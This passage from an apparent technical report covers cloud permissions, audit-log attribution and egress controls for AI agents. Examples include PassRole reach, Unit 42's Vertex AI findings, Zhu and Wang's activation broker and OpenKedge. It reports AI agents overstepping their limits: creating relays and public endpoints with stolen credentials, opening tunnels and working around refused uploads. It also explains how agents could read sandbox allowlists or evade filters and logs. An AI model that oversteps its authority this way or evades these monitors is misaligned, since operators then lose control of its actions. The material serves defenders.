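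AWS explains that the role must also trust the service that receives it. This check doesn't help much against an over-broad PassRole permission, because the powerful roles in an account may well already trust the service that runs servers. AWS's *Grant permissions to attach an IAM role to an instance* warns that a wildcard in place of the role's name lets the caller pass any role in the account to a server. Using role tags to limit the permission isn't safe either, because AWS says the results are unreliable.

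Google Cloud has an equivalent. Zhu and Wang note that a caller needs permission to act as a service account (Google's name for an identity that programs use) before attaching that account to a resource. Azure similarly requires permission to assign an existing managed identity to a server.

An agent's own policies therefore understate what it can reach. If the agent can run programs on the servers it launches, it can in practice use the permissions of every role that it may pass:

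*Reach*(agent) = *Permitted*(agent) ∪ *Permitted*(*r*₁) ∪ *Permitted*(*r*₂) ∪ …

The list *r*₁, *r*₂, … has to include any roles that the passed roles can themselves pass. In the example it contains only `web-server`. If that role can read the customer database, the deployment agent effectively can too, even though the policies of `deployer` don't mention a database.

Creating a new user or role raises the same problem. AWS lets an administrator allow someone to create users only if each new user gets a specified permissions boundary. In AWS's example, an employee called Zhang can create users on this condition. He has no access to storage, but a user he creates can have it, and AWS points out that the administrator is in effect trusting Zhang with storage too. The condition limits the permissions a creator can give a new user, but those permissions can still exceed his own.

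Passing a role leaves no audit log entry of its own, so AWS directs reviewers investigating an incident to the entry for the server or function that received the role. A caller needs PassRole permission to choose a role for a service. However, some services have a default role that AWS links to them, and a caller who doesn't name this role needs no PassRole permission for the service to use it.

### A default that was wider than the task

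Google's Vertex AI includes Agent Engine, a service for hosting agents. A customer who deployed an agent there got a Google-managed identity by default. *Double Agents*, by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, examines what that identity could do.

The researchers built and deployed a test agent with a tool that exposed the identity's credentials, then used those credentials. They could list and read every storage bucket in the customer's project. They could also download container images from which Google builds the hosting service, stored in private repositories that an ordinary customer identity could not open. In the Google-run project that hosted the agent, they found deployment files. One file mentioned another restricted bucket, but the credentials did not give them access to that bucket.

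The credentials also had overly broad default scopes. Scopes determine which Google APIs a token can be used with, and these extended to Gmail, Calendar and Drive. Unit 42 says the scopes alone gave no access to anybody's mail or documents, because the identity lacked the matching IAM permissions. But customers couldn't edit the scopes, so if someone later granted those permissions by mistake, the scopes would not have stopped the agent.

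A customer who approved an agent to answer questions about office opening hours would also have given it an identity that could read everything the project stored, even if nobody had misconfigured anything. The permissions were for reading, so the finding does not show that the agent could have created further resources in the project. An attacker would first have needed to compromise the agent or persuade the customer to deploy a malicious one. Palo Alto Networks sells products against this kind of risk, but Google's own documentation listed the permissions its researchers object to.

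In response, Google revised the documentation to explain which accounts and resources Vertex AI uses. It recommended that customers supply their own service account so that they can grant the agent only the permissions it needs. Google also told the researchers that other controls prevent the default identity from altering the production images, and it changed the deployment process the researchers had used. Unit 42 does not report that Google narrowed the default permissions. If it did not, customers who never read the documentation are no better protected than before.

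### Credentials for one task at a time

A role that covers all of an agent's work grants more permissions than a single tool call needs. AWS recommends that an agent request fresh temporary credentials for each tool call, with a session policy that allows only what the tool requires. In its sample code, an agent assumes a data role for one hour with a session policy that limits it to reading, even if the role allows more. The operator can then maintain one role for the agent and narrow its permissions for each tool.

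Adding a session policy to each call works only when the operator controls the agent's code. Someone who uses a ready-made coding assistant, such as Claude Code or Amazon's Kiro, chooses a role in a configuration file and can't add a policy to each call. AWS advises these users to set up separate roles for agents, narrower than the equivalent roles for people, and to put boundaries on them. If a developer lets the assistant use their own role instead, a boundary on that role also restricts the developer.

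AWS's managed tool servers add a mark to the requests they send. If an agent and a developer share a role, a policy can deny deletions in marked requests without restricting the developer's direct requests. AWS also publishes a policy that denies every marked request across an organization. Neither policy affects calls from a command shell, which carry no mark.

Rules for creating resources should also distinguish the permissions used to set something up from those that remain afterwards. AWS's *Understanding permissions* draws this distinction for outside suppliers who install products in a customer's account. During installation, the supplier holds temporary permissions to create servers, a bucket and a role. A boundary limits the new role to starting and stopping servers, reading input and writing results, even if someone later rewrites the role's policies. The same arrangement would suit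 an agent that builds infrastructure. Its authority to create resources would end with the session, and the boundary would continue to limit what those resources could do.

Short-lived credentials limit how long a stolen or misused credential can be used, but an agent can do a great deal in an hour. Their expiry also doesn't affect any server or long-term key the agent creates in that hour, so somebody has to examine those resources to control them.

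### Zhu and Wang: approving the request and approving the result

Zhu and Wang treat whether an agent may use a new resource as a separate decision. An account's owner can approve a purchase or creation request, and the provider can deliver exactly what was ordered, without anyone deciding whether the agent may use it. They call this missing check the post-fulfillment activation gap.

Their short proof shows that checks on the transaction can't fill this gap. Suppose that the provider can return either a read-only server or one with an administrator credential, and that all the information available to the check (the caller, service, price, scope, mandate, declared item and receipt) is the same in both cases. Any rule based only on this information must give the same answer for both servers. Accepting both lets the administrator credential through, and refusing both blocks a server that the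 policy permits. The check must therefore either examine the delivered resource or rely on a guarantee from the provider about the most that the resource could do.

AWS's PassRole permission provides this kind of guarantee for servers. The caller has to name the role, and AWS refuses any role that is not on the list. This mostly closes the gap in the deployment example, provided that nobody later broadens the `web-server` role's permissions. The gap remains for default identities like the one on Vertex AI, and for accounts, keys and services that an agent obtains from outside companies, where no such permission applies.

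Zhu and Wang divide an acquisition into six steps:

1. **Propose.** The agent asks for a specific resource, and the system checks the request against its grant. Approval at this point covers only the attempt to obtain the resource.
2. **Reserve.** The system sets aside whatever the acquisition will use up, such as money or quota.
3. **Dispatch.** It records the request durably and sends it to the provider.
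4. **Quarantine.** A broker, which is software between the agent and the provider, receives the resource. The agent can't use it yet. For a cloud server, this can mean creating it switched off or without a network route.
5. **Resolve.** The broker asks the provider what the resource can really do, including its identity, network access and ability to create further identities. If it can't establish some property, it assumes the worst that the evidence permits or refuses.
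6. **Activate.** The system decides whether the agent may hold this resource together with everything else it already has. It repeats the checks at the moment of approval in case something has changed.

Even after activation, the agent gets a reference instead of the real credential. The reference works only through the broker, and each use needs a single-use permit.

The design is so elaborate because three cases each defeat a simpler control. The first is the server with the wrong role, described earlier, which a check of the order and receipt would not catch.

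The four free workers in the earlier example don't trigger a spending limit. To catch them, the system has to recognize that the four aliases belong to one controller and count the workers together. Zhu and Wang therefore add up resources across all grants that share an issuer, a controller and a policy version, so that a new grant doesn't start a new count.

An agent can exceed its limit on credentials if a refund restores its allowance. An agent permitted one active credential could buy one, get a refund, and buy another, leaving two working credentials even though the budget balances. In Zhu and Wang's system, payment, delivery and authority have separate records, and a refund changes only the payment record. The agent can replace the first credential once the provider supplies evidence that nobody can use it.

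A policy might allow an agent to read sensitive files or to publish data outside the company, but not both. Checking each resource separately would approve one that reads the files and then another that publishes data. Only a rule that covers all the agent's resources together can block the second one.

#### What the proofs assume

Zhu and Wang prove eight theorems about the system. According to these, for example, no resource becomes usable without activation, and splitting an order into parts doesn't get round a limit. The proofs depend on eleven assumptions:

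- Every acquisition, activation and protected use goes through the broker.
- Nobody can forge the grants, provider evidence or identity records.
- The inspection of a new resource never understates its powers.
- The system can trace every alias to its real controller.
- The software implements the policy definitions correctly.
- Each change to the records happens completely or not at all, and survives a crash.
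- The provider can confirm, even after a timeout, whether an operation took place.
- The system can read the current version of every policy and revocation when it needs to.
- The evidence about money and quota is sound.
- The check on a use and the use itself happen as one indivisible step.
- The rules cover a finite set of cases that the software can always decide.

The requirement that everything go through the broker is the hardest to meet. The tested adapters exclude general command shells, direct network access and direct access to the container system, but a coding agent usually has at least a shell. In the Hugging Face intrusion, agents used stolen credentials to create things on other companies' platforms, where OpenAI could not have placed a broker, so the theorems would not have applied.

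Inspection is also difficult, because the broker would have to work through the whole evaluation described above for a new AWS server's role, including grants in the policies of individual resources, to learn what the server can do. Ordinary cloud services also lack the indivisible final step, since they accept a valid credential as often as someone presents it. Zhu and Wang propose placing a gateway in front of the service and treating any service that can't be contained this way as unsuitable.

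#### What the tests establish

The main test used 60 scripted cases in five classes: paid services, API quotas, computing environments, credentials and child agents. Each class had four safe cases and eight unsafe ones. The system accepted all 20 safe cases and rejected all 40 unsafe ones. It rejected 25 at activation, five at delivery and ten at use. A separately written checker reached the same decision on all 60 cases.

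Zhu and Wang also ran the 60 cases through six deliberately limited checks, such as one that tested only the price and one that tested only the access scope. All six accepted every case, including the 40 unsafe ones, because the researchers had built each case to satisfy the fields these checks covered. They say the result does not measure how often real payment or permission systems fail.

In another, more realistic test, messages from parts of two real coding assistants, Codex and Gemini CLI, went through the broker to Docker, a program that runs containers. The two safe sequences finished, and none of the 16 unsafe ones caused an unauthorized container start. No AI model chose the actions, and no cloud provider was involved. A complete case took a median of about two milliseconds, excluding storage, network and provider delays, so speed doesn't look like an obstacle.

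Registered cases like these show that the software follows its specification in situations that the researchers thought of and whose correct answers they fixed beforehand. This is useful because access-control code often fails on details such as a repeated request or an expired approval. But the cases were not a random sample, so they can't supply an error rate. Even if the 40 unsafe cases had been a random sample of real attacks, 40 successes would be compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with missing up to about 7% of attacks. For the 20 safe cases, the same calculation allows a wrongful refusal rate of up to about 14%. An agent looking for a way around the broker could also find one that no case covers.

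The researchers' review of existing standards is more discouraging than the test results. They checked 32 published parts of payment, commerce and agent protocols and of one replication benchmark for the 39 facts that activation requires. The fact was missing in 1,230 of the 1,248 combinations, and no part supplied all 39. Most of the necessary evidence would have to come from inspecting the provider, and someone would have to write and maintain an adapter for each kind of resource.

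### OpenKedge: a credential for each approved intent

*OpenKedge* (He and Yu, 2026) describes a system that makes the main decision about a change before the request reaches the cloud. The agent has no standing permission to change anything. It submits a proposal stating the outcome it wants, and the system compares this with the infrastructure's current state and a set of written policies. The system can then approve the proposal, reject it or refer it to a person.

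Approval produces what He and Yu call an execution contract, *C* = (*a*, *R*, *T*), where *a* is the permitted action, *R* the resources it may affect and *T* the expiry time. The system turns the contract into temporary AWS credentials with a matching session policy. He and Yu expect that attackers will sometimes manipulate the agent, and they rely on the narrow credentials to limit the damage. The system also links the proposal, the decision and the result in one record.

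They tested the design on two simulated cloud mistakes. In one, an agent proposed shutting down a server it had mistakenly identified as unused, and the system blocked the change because other services depended on the server. In the other, the system blocked an agent's proposal to shrink a cluster during peak traffic. A conventional permission check would have allowed both changes if the agent's role permitted them, because it doesn't check dependencies or traffic. Evaluating a policy took 11 milliseconds on average, and the system handled up to 3,200 changes a second.

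Neither mistake involved creating anything, and the design is less suited to creation. A contract to shut down a server can list that server's identifier, but AWS assigns a new server's identifier only when it creates the server, so a contract to create one has to describe in advance what is acceptable, including the role. The design also has no quarantine. When the temporary credentials expire, the agent loses its authority to create servers, but a server it has already created keeps running with whatever role it received. He and Yu state a theorem that every change in the system is valid and authorized, but the theorem assumes that the design meets certain conditions, and two simulated refusals are weak evidence that it does.

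The two designs complement each other. OpenKedge can check whether this is a sensible time to create a server, which Zhu and Wang largely leave to others. Zhu and Wang's broker can then check what was actually created. Both depend on the agent having no other route to the cloud, so they do little for an operator who leaves an administrator key on the agent's machine.

### What strict permissions cost

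Tight permissions can interrupt legitimate work. In AWS's example, Zhang forgets to attach the required permissions boundary to a new user, so AWS refuses the request until he adds it. An agent that gets the same refusal may correct the request, give up, or look for another way to finish the task. For example, an agent whose upload is refused may create a second bucket without authorization. Operators can reduce this risk by telling the agent which refusals are final and what to do after one.

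Sensible rules also block some sensible actions. One sample policy from He and Yu prevents an agent with a low trust score from changing a business's opening status within an hour of the owner changing it. This stops an agent with old information from overriding the owner's decision, but it also stops an agent that correctly notices, 20 minutes later, that the owner pressed the wrong button from fixing the mistake.

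Policies also need upkeep. AWS observes that developers add permissions as an agent gains tools and leave the old ones in place, so an agent that started with read-only access can end up able to write and delete across several services. It recommends reviewing agents' roles every quarter. Amazon blamed a misconfigured role for an outage that involved Kiro.

The number of actions available in the cloud makes precise policies harder to write. According to AWS, a boundary can have at most 6,144 characters. That is too short to list every action a versatile agent may take, so administrators use wildcards such as "everything in the server service". A wildcard also covers actions that AWS adds to the service later, which no one has reviewed. He and Yu list their reliance on handwritten policies as a current limitation, and Zhu and Wang's system also needs handwritten rules, in addition to the adapters.

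Referring uncertain cases to a person works only while there are few of them. Suppose a company's agents make 5,000 creation and configuration requests a day, and its policy refers 2% of them to a reviewer. At three minutes each, those 100 requests take five hours. A reviewer who has found nothing wrong in the first 90 will probably not spend three minutes on each of the last ten. Asking can still be worthwhile. In the comparison of coding agents described earlier, the program that asks before it continues had by far the lower rate of overreach, although the two programs also differed in other ways.

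An approval prompt should list what the new resource will be able to read, change and create. If the prompt reads only "launch one server with role `web-server`", the reviewer has to look up the role to know what they are approving. It makes sense to approve routine launches automatically and send reviewers only requests that involve new identities, long-term keys, public endpoints or roles that are not on the approved list.

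## Audit logs: what they record and whom they name

When a permission system allows a request that the agent's task did not require, the account owner usually has to learn about it from the audit log. AWS CloudTrail, Google Cloud Audit Logs and the Azure activity log all record the creation of resources by default. They record far less about how those resources are used afterwards unless the customer enables more logging.

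### What the logs cover by default

According to AWS's *Working with CloudTrail event history*, every customer gets a free, uneditable 90-day history of control-plane requests. Google Cloud's *Cloud Audit Logs overview* describes an Admin Activity log that customers can't turn off, and Google Cloud keeps its entries for 400 days. Microsoft's *Activity log in Azure Monitor* says that Azure collects entries automatically, doesn't let customers change or delete them, and deletes them after 90 days.

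| Log | Always on | Customer must turn on | Default retention | Ways to keep it longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS CloudTrail | Control-plane requests | Data-plane requests; requests through private network endpoints | 90 days | A "trail", which copies entries to a storage bucket for as long as the customer likes |
| Google Cloud Audit Logs | Changes to resources and permissions | Reads of settings and access to stored data, except in the BigQuery database service | 400 days for changes | Copies to another destination |
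| Azure activity log | Creation, change and deletion of resources | Data-plane requests | 90 days | Export to a log store, for up to 12 years |

With these defaults, AWS logs record an agent creating a bucket but not the agent then writing a customer table to it. Data-plane logs are off because they are large, and AWS charges extra for them. Customers can save money by logging only the buckets that hold sensitive files, but a fixed list won't include a bucket that an agent creates later. Selecting a whole resource type, which AWS also allows, is better here because it covers new buckets too. The defaults also affect alerts. Google Cloud's *Agent Platform Threat Detection overview* lists a detector for agents investigating their own permissions, which relies on a log that is off by default.

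Google Cloud doesn't create Data Access entries for resources that people can reach without logging in, even if the customer has enabled that log. Google says this protects end users' identities. So if an agent makes a bucket public, the Admin Activity log will record the permission change, but the audit logs won't show who downloaded the files.

AWS and Google both put agents' tool calls in a log category that customers have to turn on. Google's MCP servers write Data Access logs. AWS classifies the calls that its managed MCP servers make to other services as data events, its term for data-plane entries, and tells customers to enable data-event logging to capture them. Read literally, this means that the default event history could omit a bucket created through the managed server, although it would include the same bucket created from a command shell. AWS states in the server's documentation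 that the server's activity appears in the event history, but the sample entry there is a data event, which the event history doesn't display. An operator should enable data-event logging and then create a test bucket through the server to see what is recorded.

If a resource breaks nothing, the default 90-day record of its creation can expire before anyone notices it. At OpenAI, the alert of July 19 came exactly 90 days after the first known agent-written file was placed on the package server. If that file had been a cloud resource, the default record of its creation would have been expiring just as the investigation began. On Azure, only the activity log stores who created a resource, so a customer who finds an unfamiliar server after four months and never exported the log can't look up its creator.

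Each search of the default AWS history covers only one account and one Region (a geographic group of data centers), and can filter on only one attribute besides time. A company with 20 accounts and 15 Regions would need 300 searches to find every new load balancer. A trail can collect entries from all the accounts and Regions in one place.

Entries also take time to arrive. AWS says CloudTrail entries take about five minutes on average, but doesn't guarantee this. The security company Tracebit found that most arrived within just over five minutes, and that entries from the server service took twice as long on average as those from storage. Azure's log entries usually take 3 to 20 minutes. A monitoring tool adds its own processing time, and Google Cloud's *Understand data availability for search* notes that the tool can't shorten the delay at the source. The agents' proxy on Hugging Face was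 relaying traffic five minutes after they deployed it, so an alert that depended on a log like CloudTrail would have arrived at about the time the channel came into use, or later.

A missing entry is weak evidence that nothing happened. AWS's *Elastic Load Balancing events* describes delivery to CloudTrail as "best effort".

### A new load balancer, field by field

AWS publishes a sample CloudTrail entry for a new load balancer that faces the internet, the kind of resource that OpenAI's agents created in July. The main fields are:

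| Field | Value in the sample | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| `userIdentity` | IAM user `Alice`, her account number and the ID of her access key | Whose credential signed the request |
| `eventTime` | April 1, 2016, 15:31:48 UTC | When the request was made |
| `eventSource`, `eventName` | The load-balancing service, `CreateLoadBalancer` | Which service and which action |
| `awsRegion` | `us-west-2` | Where the resource is |
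| `sourceIPAddress` | `198.51.100.1` | The network address the request came from |
| `userAgent` | AWS's command-line program on Windows | The program that sent the request, as that program describes itself |
| `requestParameters` | Name `my-load-balancer`, scheme `internet-facing`, two subnets, one security group | What the caller asked for |
| `responseElements` | A public address, a permanent identifier and the state `provisioning` | What AWS returned |
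| `requestID`, `eventID` | Two long codes | The request and the log entry |

This is a good record of what happened. A reviewer can see that a request signed with Alice's key asked for an internet-facing load balancer, and that AWS accepted the request and had started building it. The address in the response is where outsiders would connect. (The response also contains a creation time ten days after the request, presumably an error in the sample.)

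The entry shows only part of the load balancer's exposure. It gives the ID of the security group, which is a set of firewall rules, but not the rules themselves. It also omits the ports the load balancer accepts traffic on, because a separate request sets them for this newer type of load balancer. AWS's sample entry for the older type includes them. The reviewer has to find the separate request to know whether the load balancer could pass any data.

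An entry for a new access key has the same layout, with the new key's ID in the response. A reviewer can search later entries for that ID to find what anyone did with the key.

Suppose Alice says that she has never seen this load balancer and that her coding assistant must have made it. The entry can't confirm or refute this. The assistant uses her key, runs on her laptop and uses the same command-line program, so the identity, address and program would be the same in both cases. The entry also has no field for the prompt, task or reason, so even if the assistant did create the load balancer, the entry doesn't show whether Alice asked for it.

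### Attribution

Attribution means establishing who decided on a logged action and for which task. It succeeds if only one combination of decision-maker and task fits the available records, and that combination is the true one. It partly succeeds if all the combinations that fit have the same decision-maker but different tasks. The number of combinations that fit depends mostly on how the operator issues credentials.

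If an agent uses a person's credentials, a log entry under those credentials could come from the person or any agent that the person runs. For a developer with two assistants on one laptop, each entry has at least three possible sources. Calls made through one of AWS's managed MCP servers are marked in the log, so the developer almost certainly did not make them directly, but either assistant could have. If an entry is unmarked, all the possible sources remain, since the developer could have made the call directly and either assistant may have used a command shell.

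When an audit log entry names a service account shared by many agents, the operator can normally rule out a person, but any agent with the credential could have taken the action. OpenAI's workloads shared a credential for the package server. The operator can partly solve the problem without creating more accounts by giving each agent its own key for the service account. The identity section of a Google Cloud audit entry has a field for the key's name, which would distinguish the agents. But the operator would then have to protect a long-term key for each agent.

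When each agent has its own identity, a log entry identifies the agent but not the task it was working on. A deployment agent may handle thirty requests in a morning. If it handles them one at a time, a reviewer can use the entry's timestamp to find the right request. If it works on several at once, the reviewer may know which agent created a public endpoint but not whether the task called for one.

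Giving each task its own identity comes closest to fully identifying the source of each call. On AWS, the operator's software can request new temporary credentials for each task and put the task's number in the session name, which appears in later log entries. The software can also attach tags, such as one that marks the session as AI-driven. These tags appear in the log entry for the credential request, which a reviewer can match to later calls by session name. AWS's sample code uses the fixed session name `mcp-server-session`. If an operator copies it unchanged, every session will have the same name, and a reviewer will need the temporary key IDs to tell them apart.

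Whoever requests the credentials chooses the name and tags. If the agent can request them, it can label its work as somebody else's, so the request should come from software the agent can't change.

Even a separate identity for every task doesn't always show who was responsible. If someone steals a task's credentials and uses them, the log entries point to the agent, and a reviewer may wrongly blame it. Resources that an agent creates also act under their own identities. When the deployment agent launches a server with the role `web-server`, the server's later requests appear under `web-server` rather than the agent's role. Similarly, according to AWS's *How CloudTrail works*, a single request to AWS's service for building many resources from one template can lead to many further calls by AWS itself. The `invokedBy` field identifies these calls.

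### The agent identities that the providers offer

AWS, Google and Microsoft have all added ways to recognize agents in their logs, and they work quite differently.

AWS's managed MCP servers keep the developer's identity in the log entry and add the server's name. In AWS's sample entry, `aws-mcp.amazonaws.com` appears in three fields: `invokedBy`, `sourceIPAddress` and `userAgent`. Customers can filter on any of these fields, and callers can't forge the server's name because AWS adds it. However, it replaces the IP address and program name that would otherwise help identify the developer's machine, and it doesn't distinguish between agents. For servers that customers run themselves, AWS relies on the session tags described above.

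Google Cloud's *What's new in IAM* describes Agent Identity, which gives each agent a new type of identity, separate from those of people and service accounts. Google Cloud ties this identity to the resource that hosts the agent and confirms it with a certificate that lasts 24 hours. By default, workloads don't share it, and developers can't generate long-lived keys for it. When an agent acts for a user, the log shows both the agent's identity and the user's, which removes the main confusion in Alice's case.

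The identity belongs to one deployment of the agent. If an operator deletes an agent and deploys an identical one under the same display name, the replacement gets a new identity. A reviewer who searches for the current identity will miss whatever the earlier deployment created, so operators need to keep a list of old identities and the dates each was in use. Agent Identity is available only on three of Google's hosting services, so a coding assistant on a laptop doesn't get one.

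Audit entries in Entra, Microsoft's identity service, now include a property called `agentType`, and any value other than `notAgentic` means that an agent was involved. Another property, `blueprintId`, links an agent to the template it came from, which many agents can share. As recently as June 2026, Microsoft's documentation stated that audit logs didn't distinguish agents by default and that customers had to look up each identity separately.

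The new labels help only customers who look for them. Microsoft records the creation of an agent's identity as "Add service principal", the same activity name it uses for ordinary programs. Microsoft's *Extend Sign-In Log Monitoring to Cover Agent Identity Traffic* warns that existing alert rules don't recognize the new labels. A program that reads the log through Microsoft's API must send a special header to receive two of the labels, including the one for an agent with a user account. The Entra logs cover sign-ins and changes to identities, while the activity log covers new servers and load balancers, so to attribute an Azure load balancer, a reviewer would take the identity from the activity log and look it up in Entra.

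All three schemes help most with agents that the operator has deliberately set up on the provider's services. But a security team may worry most about an agent that a developer recently installed and gave an administrator's key.

### Joining the log to the agent trace

To find the task behind a log entry, a reviewer has to match the entry to the right place in the right agent trace. The most reliable way is to use an identifier that appears in both. AWS assigns an ID to every API request and returns it with the response. If the trace stores this ID, the reviewer can match it to the log exactly. But the AWS command-line program doesn't normally print the ID, so the trace of an agent that works in a shell usually lacks it.

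Calls through the AWS MCP Server are easier to match. According to AWS, the log entry for a tool call also contains the request and session IDs. If the user signed in through a browser, the entries for later calls also contain an identifier for that sign-in. Tool names can differ slightly between the agent's software and the log. For example, a tool that the software lists as `aws___retrieve_skill` appears in the log as `retrieve_skill`, so a program that matches on names alone would miss it.

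Without a shared request ID, the reviewer has to rely on the session and the time. For example, two agents might run on the same machine with the same temporary credential. Agent A has to put a public documentation site online, while Agent B has to set up an internal test service that the company's rules forbid exposing to the internet. Their traces contain each command with its start and finish times, but not its output or any request IDs.

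| Time (UTC) | Record | Content |
|---|---|---|
| 14:02:10 to 14:02:40 | Trace of agent A | Ran `deploy.sh` |
| 14:02:15 to 14:02:45 | Trace of agent B | Ran `deploy.sh` |
| 14:02:21 | Audit log | Created internal load balancer `lb-1` |
| 14:02:33 | Audit log | Created internet-facing load balancer `lb-2` |

Both log entries have the same identity, session, address and program, and both were recorded while both commands were running. Even if the reviewer knows that each agent created one load balancer, there are two ways to assign them. Either both agents did their jobs, or agent B created a public endpoint that its rules forbade. Assigning `lb-2` to agent A because A's task called for something public would assume that the agents stuck to their tasks, which is what the reviewer is trying to find out.

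Separate session names, such as `docs-811` and `test-812`, would have settled the question, as would request IDs in the traces. More precise clocks would not have helped, because the two commands overlapped.

Matching log entries to agents by time gets harder as more agents share a credential. If *n* agents share one and each has a command running for a fraction *p* of the time, independently of the others, then when one agent causes an entry, an average of (*n* − 1)*p* other agents could also have caused it. For 50 agents that each run commands 20% of the time, that average is 9.8. Alibaba's team matched ROME's traffic to its traces by time, but it had repeated violations to compare, whereas an agent may create a spare access key only once.

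*Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) cites a study that replayed existing agent logs through a monitor and found that they never included timestamps and rarely included approvals. Shah and Kathrotia propose that the software around the model write a record each time information moves between the prompt, the session's history, the agent's memory and the outside world. Each record would include the time, the session and step, who was responsible, which approval applied and how often the agent had already used that approval. The model wouldn't write any of this itself, since it may misreport what it read or why it acted.

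Shah and Kathrotia's design also addresses a subtler way a trace can mislead a reviewer. When a conversation gets too long, the software often replaces older parts with a summary. In one set of tests they cite, such summaries kept on average only 17% of the user's constraints. Suppose an operator writes "no public endpoints" at the start of a long task, and the agent creates one six hours later. A trace that contains only the original prompt and the tool calls would suggest that the agent ignored the rule. A record of what each summary left out could show that the rule was no longer in the model's context. The endpoint is unauthorized either way, but if the agent ignored the rule, the operator would change the model or its permissions, whereas if a summary dropped the rule, the operator would exempt it from summarization.

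Shah and Kathrotia tested their records on 240 runs into which they had inserted faults, and found violations that didn't show up in logs of tool calls alone. Because they chose the faults, the result shows that the extra fields are useful, but not how often real investigations would need them. The records also don't cover what an agent does through a route the software doesn't log.

Matching the two records is worthwhile even when nothing seems to have gone wrong. *Beyond Task Completion* (Akshathala, Adnan and colleagues, 2025) describes cloud-management agents that finished their tasks in a production environment but departed from expected policies, and existing assessments did not detect these departures.

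### Acts that happen in somebody else's log

Some agent actions leave no entry in the customer's own cloud audit log. When AISI's agents opened GitHub accounts, they made no request to AISI's cloud account, so its audit logs could not have recorded the new accounts. GitHub has records of the sign-ups and of what the accounts did. If a new account requires a confirmation email or a payment, the email provider or the bank also has a record. AISI's agent traces would show the agents' actions, and a network log might show a connection to GitHub.

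An agent that uses someone else's exposed credential is harder to find because the records appear under the victim's name. According to AWS, CloudTrail delivers control-plane and data-plane entries to the accounts of the caller and the resource owner. With a stolen key, the caller's account is the victim's, so the victim may have a complete record of a new server in their account while the company whose agent created it has none. Google Cloud similarly writes Data Access entries to the project that holds the data.

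The victim's log may not lead back to the agent either. If the agent runs on a Google Cloud server that has no external address and belongs to an organization other than the victim's, Google replaces the server's network address in the victim's log with `gce-internal-ip`. The victim can see that the request came from inside Google's cloud but would need Google's help to learn more.

AWS offers a partial exception. A company can route its servers' requests to AWS through a private connection called a VPC endpoint and turn on a log of those requests. AWS delivers the log entries only to the endpoint's owner. If an agent on the company's network sent a request through the endpoint with a key from someone else's account, the company should get a record of it. The log is off by default, costs extra and covers only requests to AWS. If an agent used a token stolen from a Hugging Face user, the company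 would have to learn of it from its agent trace, its network records or a call from Hugging Face.

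## Outbound channels and the control of network traffic

When an agent uses a stolen key on someone else's platform, the agent's operator may have no audit log entry of the request. But the request has to leave the operator's network first, and the operator can block it there without knowing whose key it carries.

An outbound data channel is any path by which data can leave a protected environment for a place that the operator doesn't control. A path counts even if nobody has used it yet. Agents have five main kinds available:

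| Channel | How data leaves | Main control | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct connection | A program inside connects to an outside site | A firewall that refuses outbound traffic by default | Network flow log, with addresses and times |
| Tunnel opened from inside | A program inside opens a lasting connection, and outsiders send commands back through it, as with ROME | The same firewall, plus a proxy that reads the traffic | Flow log; the agent trace shows who opened the tunnel |
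| Write to outside storage | The agent saves a file in a bucket that belongs to someone else | Rules on which identity may write and whose bucket may receive | Storage logs, or the log of the company's private connection to the storage service, if either is on |
| Relay | A permitted service forwards or fetches data for the agent | Isolating the relay, or limiting what it may fetch | The relay's own request log |
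| New public endpoint | Outsiders connect to a new server, load balancer or bucket and collect the data | Refusing permission to create it | Control-plane audit log |

These kinds of channel overlap, since an upload to a storage bucket owned by an outsider may also be a direct connection. Blocking incoming traffic helps only against the public endpoint, because in the other four cases a machine inside the network opens the connection.

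Relays are the hardest outbound channels to investigate. The operator's firewall log shows only a routine connection from a sandbox to an internal package server. The outside destination appears only in the package server's log, and an agent that controls the server may be able to alter that log.

### Filters at the edge of the network

Operators usually start with default denial, in which the firewall refuses every outbound connection to a destination that isn't on an allowlist. A blocklist works poorly for agents because anyone can register a new domain in minutes. Operators also learn of omissions from an allowlist sooner, because developers complain when a task fails for lack of a site it needs, while a dangerous site missing from a blocklist prompts no complaint.

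An ordinary firewall reads the address and port of a connection but can't read encrypted traffic, so it can allow or block GitHub but can't distinguish a download from an upload. An inspecting proxy can distinguish them because it decrypts each request, checks the requested action and the credential, and encrypts the request again before sending it on. The operator makes the proxy the only way out of the sandbox and configures the sandbox's programs to trust it. The proxy gives the operator much finer control, but it handles every password and file in readable form, so it needs strong protection of its own.

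Pluto Security (2026) found that Claude Managed Agents, a service in which Anthropic hosts agents for its customers, uses a proxy to inspect network traffic. Requests need a signed token to pass the proxy. As of April 2026, this token contained the full list of permitted hosts, and any process in the sandbox could read it. An agent could therefore find out exactly where it was allowed to send data, including any host the operator had permitted carelessly.

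The filter can also fail. According to ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Patches Claude Code Vulnerability That Could Bypass Sandbox Restrictions* (2026), the coding assistant Claude Code sends its outbound traffic through a local allowlist proxy, and a flaw could have let traffic reach hosts that weren't on the list. Anthropic has fixed the flaw, but a second firewall outside the machine would have limited any damage before the fix.

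Name lookups need their own filter. Before a program connects to a site by name, it asks a resolver for the site's numeric address. If the resolver doesn't know it, it passes the question on, eventually to a server that the domain's owner runs. The question can therefore carry a little data to an outsider even if the firewall blocks the connection that would normally follow. A name-lookup filter answers only questions about approved domains.

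AWS's *Network architecture* describes a sample setup for coding agents that combines a domain name filter with a firewall that permits only encrypted web traffic. The filter can run in an observe-only mode, so an operator can see which names the agents look up before blocking any. Flow logs record the IP addresses that agents connect to, and lookup logs record the domain names they request. AWS warns that an agent can still bypass the filter by connecting directly to an IP address it already has. To prevent this, the operator also needs an allowlist of addresses or a proxy that all outbound traffic must pass through.

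### Whose bucket receives the file

Suppose a company's agent analyzes sales data and saves its reports in S3, AWS's storage service. The firewall has to permit S3's address, but other AWS customers' buckets share that address, so the rule also lets the agent save the company's customer table in a stranger's bucket. The stranger only has to write a bucket policy that accepts the company's role. AWS describes an employee setting up a bucket in a personal account to accept uploads made with corporate credentials.

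The operator has to check two things that the address doesn't reveal, namely who is writing and who owns the bucket. AWS calls a set of such rules a data perimeter. These are the possible combinations:

| Identity belongs to | Bucket belongs to | Example | Rule that refuses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company | The company | The agent saves its report | None |
| The company | A stranger | The agent copies customer data out under its own role | A rule on the company's identities |
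| A stranger | A stranger | The agent uses a leaked key to store data in the key owner's account | A rule on the company's network |
| A stranger | The company | An outsider reads a bucket that the agent made public | A rule on the company's buckets |

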